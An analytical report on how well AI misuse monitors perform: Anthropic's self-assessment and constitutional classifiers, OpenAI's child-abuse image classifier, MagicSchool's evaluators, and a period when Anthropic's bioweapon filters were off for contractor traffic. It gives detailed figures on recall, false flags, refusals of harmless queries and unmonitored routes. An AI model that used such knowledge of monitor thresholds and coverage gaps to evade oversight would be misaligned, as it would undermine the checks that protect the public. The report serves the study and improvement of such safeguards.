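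凤凰网 reports that Anthropic runs self-assessment in the background and doesn't use it to block conversations, so an attacker can't learn which wording triggered a flag. The system groups each day's flags by organisation and refers accounts with several high-priority flags to the safety team. This is a form of integration, and it makes a 1% false-positive rate easier to tolerate. But a company with 10,000 benign conversations a day would still collect about 100 false flags, so the method relies heavily on the priority scores.

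In one investigation, self-assessment found that a single customer had committed more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). Other tools had missed them, according to 凤凰网. If each violation had independently had a one-in-1,000 chance of being flagged, those tools would have raised about 100 flags. Either they didn't check for this kind of harm, or they repeatedly made the same error. In either case, more data from the same customer wouldn't have helped.

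### A classifier for images of child abuse

Images of child sexual abuse are easier to define than most misuse because possessing them is a crime in most places whatever the owner's purpose, so a monitor doesn't need to determine the sender's intent. To find images that investigators have already verified, platforms use hash matching, which compares each upload with digital fingerprints of known material, much as a radio receiver can check for a signal whose pattern it has stored. New images have no fingerprint to match, so platforms need a classifier to find them.

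OpenAI (2026) released one in November with a model card, a document that describes how a model was built and how well it performs. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) calls it the first model card for a classifier of this kind. (ROOST makes free safety software and worked with OpenAI on the release.)

In a test on user-uploaded images, OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) also reports that flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse. This follows from the first result, since finding the same number of abusive images with 52% as many flags raises precision by a factor of 1/0.52, or about 1.9.

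The comparison doesn't show either tool's precision, which could have risen from 5% to 10% or from 40% to 77%, or their recall, since both could be missing the same images. A small gain in separation can be enough to halve the number of images that reviewers have to look at. If most flags are false and the old false-positive rate was 0.1%, keeping recall at 80% with 48% fewer false flags raises the required d′ from 3.93 to about 4.12, an increase of 0.4 dB.

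Three companies tested the classifier early, and each reported a different measure. At fal, reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material, which is precision at a strict threshold. At invideo AI, one flagged case in four led to a ban, a rate that depends on the company's rules as well as the classifier. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations, which is recall for one type of image.

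According to ROOST, OpenAI explains in the card that precision on a test set can differ greatly from precision on live traffic because of the base rate, as with the misuse benchmarks described earlier. An organisation therefore can't plan its staffing around the precision reported in the card. OpenAI gives the classifier only to organisations that can review flagged images and report them to NCMEC.

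Recall also varies between groups of children. In *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) report that the classifier caught about 61.3% of abusive images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups in the card. It missed abusive images of Black children 2.5 to 4 times as often. In the Gaussian model, with one threshold and equal widths, those images score on average 0.7 to 1.0 standard deviations lower than the others.

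Lowering the threshold enough to raise recall from 61.3% to 84.5% would produce about nine times as many false positives, increasing a rate of 0.1% to about 0.9%. Better training data might help more, but OpenAI depends on other organisations for its data. Rodriguez and colleagues don't know whether competing classifiers do any better, because the developers of those classifiers don't publish model cards. They also caution that the gap matters in practice only if the test set resembles real cases, and that US racial categories don't measure physical appearance.

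ROOST says the classifier is also weaker on images of the youngest children, and that OpenAI hasn't tested it on video. A single sensitivity figure wouldn't show any of these differences.

### Monitoring a model's own failures

MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, has published an unusually full account of its monitors' false flags in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026). The monitors, which the company calls evaluators, are language models that read a reply from MagicSchool's products and judge whether it fails in a particular way, such as by mishandling a student in crisis or making a mathematical error. Analysts use the flags to decide what to change in the products. A separate system moderates conversations as they happen.

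Over six months, the evaluators judged 2.5 million items and reported 140,000 failures. A second language model re-examined these failures and did not confirm 94% of them. After a vendor upgraded the model behind the factual-accuracy evaluator, the pass rate fell from 97% to 11% in a day, although the replies hadn't become less accurate.

Rohlfs and colleagues made three changes to 21 evaluators:

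- Most evaluators now judge a reply up to five times and flag it only if every run finds a failure.
- Each evaluator uses whichever of three language models suits its task best.
- Many of the instructions are softer. For example, the evaluator for excessive praise used to flag any reply with three or more praising phrases close together. Now that count isn't enough by itself.

They then compared the old and new versions on 2,482 artificial test cases:

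| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 4,002 | 88 |
| Correct flags | 24 | 43 |
| Precision | 0.6% | 48.9% |

The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain. People checked all 88 later flags by hand, but they applied fixed rules to the earlier flags and checked only the remainder by hand. The team also used the same cases to choose the new settings, so the evaluators might do worse on new cases.

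Precision on live traffic could be much lower. The 21 evaluators judged 2,482 cases each, so the 45 remaining false flags come from about 52,000 judgements, a false-positive rate of a little under 0.1%. If real failures were ten times rarer than in the test and the error rates stayed the same, precision would fall from 49% to about 9%.

Because Rohlfs and colleagues made the changes together, they can't say how much each one contributed. Requiring several runs to agree removes only the false flags that come from randomness in the judge. Repetition wasn't always necessary, since the reading-level evaluator runs only once and its flag rate still fell from 11.3% of cases to zero after changes to its model and instructions. By the rule of three, zero flags in 2,482 cases is consistent with a true flag rate of up to about 0.12%.

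Requiring unanimity can also lower recall. If a judge recognises a borderline failure 90% of the time and its errors are independent, five runs will all flag it only 59% of the time. To guard against this, the team wrote 570 severe failures, and the new evaluators caught all of them. But each evaluator had only 12 to 79 of these cases, and a perfect result on 12 is consistent with a true recall as low as 73.5%. The test also deliberately excludes moderate failures. When the runs disagree, the system records the case but leaves it out of the main queue. Rohlfs and colleagues say this would be inappropriate for a front-line moderation system.

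Finding user misuse differs from MagicSchool's task, which is to find faults in its own products. Those products don't try to evade the evaluators, and MagicSchool can miss many instances of a fault and still fix it, as long as it finds a few clear examples. A monitor looking for requests for help with a biological weapon may have only one chance, and catching a similar request from someone else doesn't undo the harm from the one it missed. MagicSchool's evaluators also mostly judge the reply alone, so they seldom have to infer what a user intends. MagicSchool's results are good evidence that a team can remove a large amount of classifier shortfall, but they don't show that a misuse monitor could reach 49% precision.

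### What benign users experience

Some operators publish how often users run into their blocking systems. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the production version of Cunningham and colleagues' cascade refused 0.05% of harmless queries during one month on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a rate 87% lower than the previous system's. Someone who sent 100 harmless queries a day would be refused about once every 20 days. False-positive rates from live use are rarely published.

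There is no matching figure for recall. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, people made 198,000 attempts to get past the classifiers and found one high-risk vulnerability. This doesn't mean the system misses only one in 198,000 harmful requests, because many attempts may have been weak and someone who finds a vulnerability can use it repeatedly.

Claude Fable 5's safeguards interrupted users much more often, triggering in under 5% of sessions at its June 2026 launch. But a session can contain many requests. If a typical session had 20 requests, each with an independent chance of triggering the safeguards, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of requests. Fable 5's classifiers also cover most of biology and much of cybersecurity, while the Sonnet figure concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

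The website Tech Jack Solutions notes that the 5% is Anthropic's own figure and an average over all users, and that developers who build on the model aren't a random sample of those users. For example, if a tenth of sessions involved biology or security work, and the safeguards were triggered in 41% of those sessions and 1% of the rest, the average would still be 5%.

The 5% includes any harmful requests that the classifiers caught and the dual-use requests that Anthropic meant to block, so it is not a false-positive rate either. If one session in 100,000 were harmful and the safeguards triggered in 5% of sessions, at most one triggered session in 5,000 would be harmful. Anthropic deliberately accepts this low proportion through the safety margin described earlier.

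The rate has since moved in both directions. *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards* (Montti, 2026) reported that the classifier Anthropic added before Fable 5 returned on 1 July could cause more false positives. Later changes to the biology and cybersecurity safeguards, however, reduced interventions. The launch figure is therefore a poor guide to the rate for Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November.

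### Traffic that no monitor saw

A monitor's error rates cover only the traffic that reaches it. If a monitor catches 78% of the harmful requests that reach it, but a tenth of all harmful requests arrive by a route it doesn't cover, its overall recall is about 70%. Improving the classifier would not catch any of the requests that arrive by that route.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, disclosed a gap of this kind. The company pays outside contractors to talk to its models and rate the replies. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons didn't run on this traffic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging, so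 reviewers had no flags to check.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 scan everything the contractors had written. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's teams and 378 from exercises in which people tried to provoke harmful replies. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations were potentially dual-use.

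How reassuring this is depends on the scan's recall, which The Next Web doesn't give. The scan flagged about nine transcripts per million exchanges, a very strict operating point. If its recall were 78% and its errors were independent, it would almost certainly have flagged at least one of any three harmful transcripts. But in the Gaussian model, a monitor with a d′ of 3.1 has a recall of only about 12% at that flag rate. It would then need about two dozen harmful transcripts to have a 95% chance of flagging at least one.

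The deliberate exercises could also have hidden real misuse. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026, someone with harmful aims could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, and a role in these exercises would have given them a reason to ask dangerous questions. Staff read a random sample of 30 of the 378 flagged transcripts from the exercises. If one of the 378 had come from such a person, the sample would have had only an 8% chance of including it, and even then its text might have looked like the rest.

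Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short. But it now thinks other, similar gaps are more likely to exist. Its February risk report hadn't considered the contractor platforms. An outside tip, not a monitor, led it to a second problem on the same platforms, where a few contractors had obtained unauthorised access to other models. For about two weeks, these included Mythos Preview without the classifiers that block biological misuse.

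### Which error measures are public

The table gives the headline results for each system. A dash means the results don't include that figure. Operators have a good reason for omitting the base rate. If one conversation in 100,000 is harmful, someone would have to read about a million randomly chosen conversations to find ten harmful ones. Reports of confirmed misuse, such as Anthropic's September report, can't supply the base rate because operators choose which cases to include.

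| System | Recall | False-positive rate | Base rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment on Fable 5 | 78%, or 94% for high-priority cases, against a stronger classifier | 1%, against the same classifier | – | – |
| OpenAI's image classifier | 61.3% to 90.3%, depending on racial group | – | – | About twice the old tool's |
| MagicSchool's evaluators | 100% on severe artificial cases | Just under 0.1% on artificial cases (calculated) | – | 49% on artificial cases |
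| Classifiers on Sonnet 4.5 | – | 0.05% of harmless queries | – | – |
| Safeguards on Fable 5 at launch | – | Triggered in under 5% of sessions, including correct flags | – | – |
| Later scan of contractor traffic | – | – | – | No clearly concerning misuse in the 62 transcripts outside internal work and exercises |
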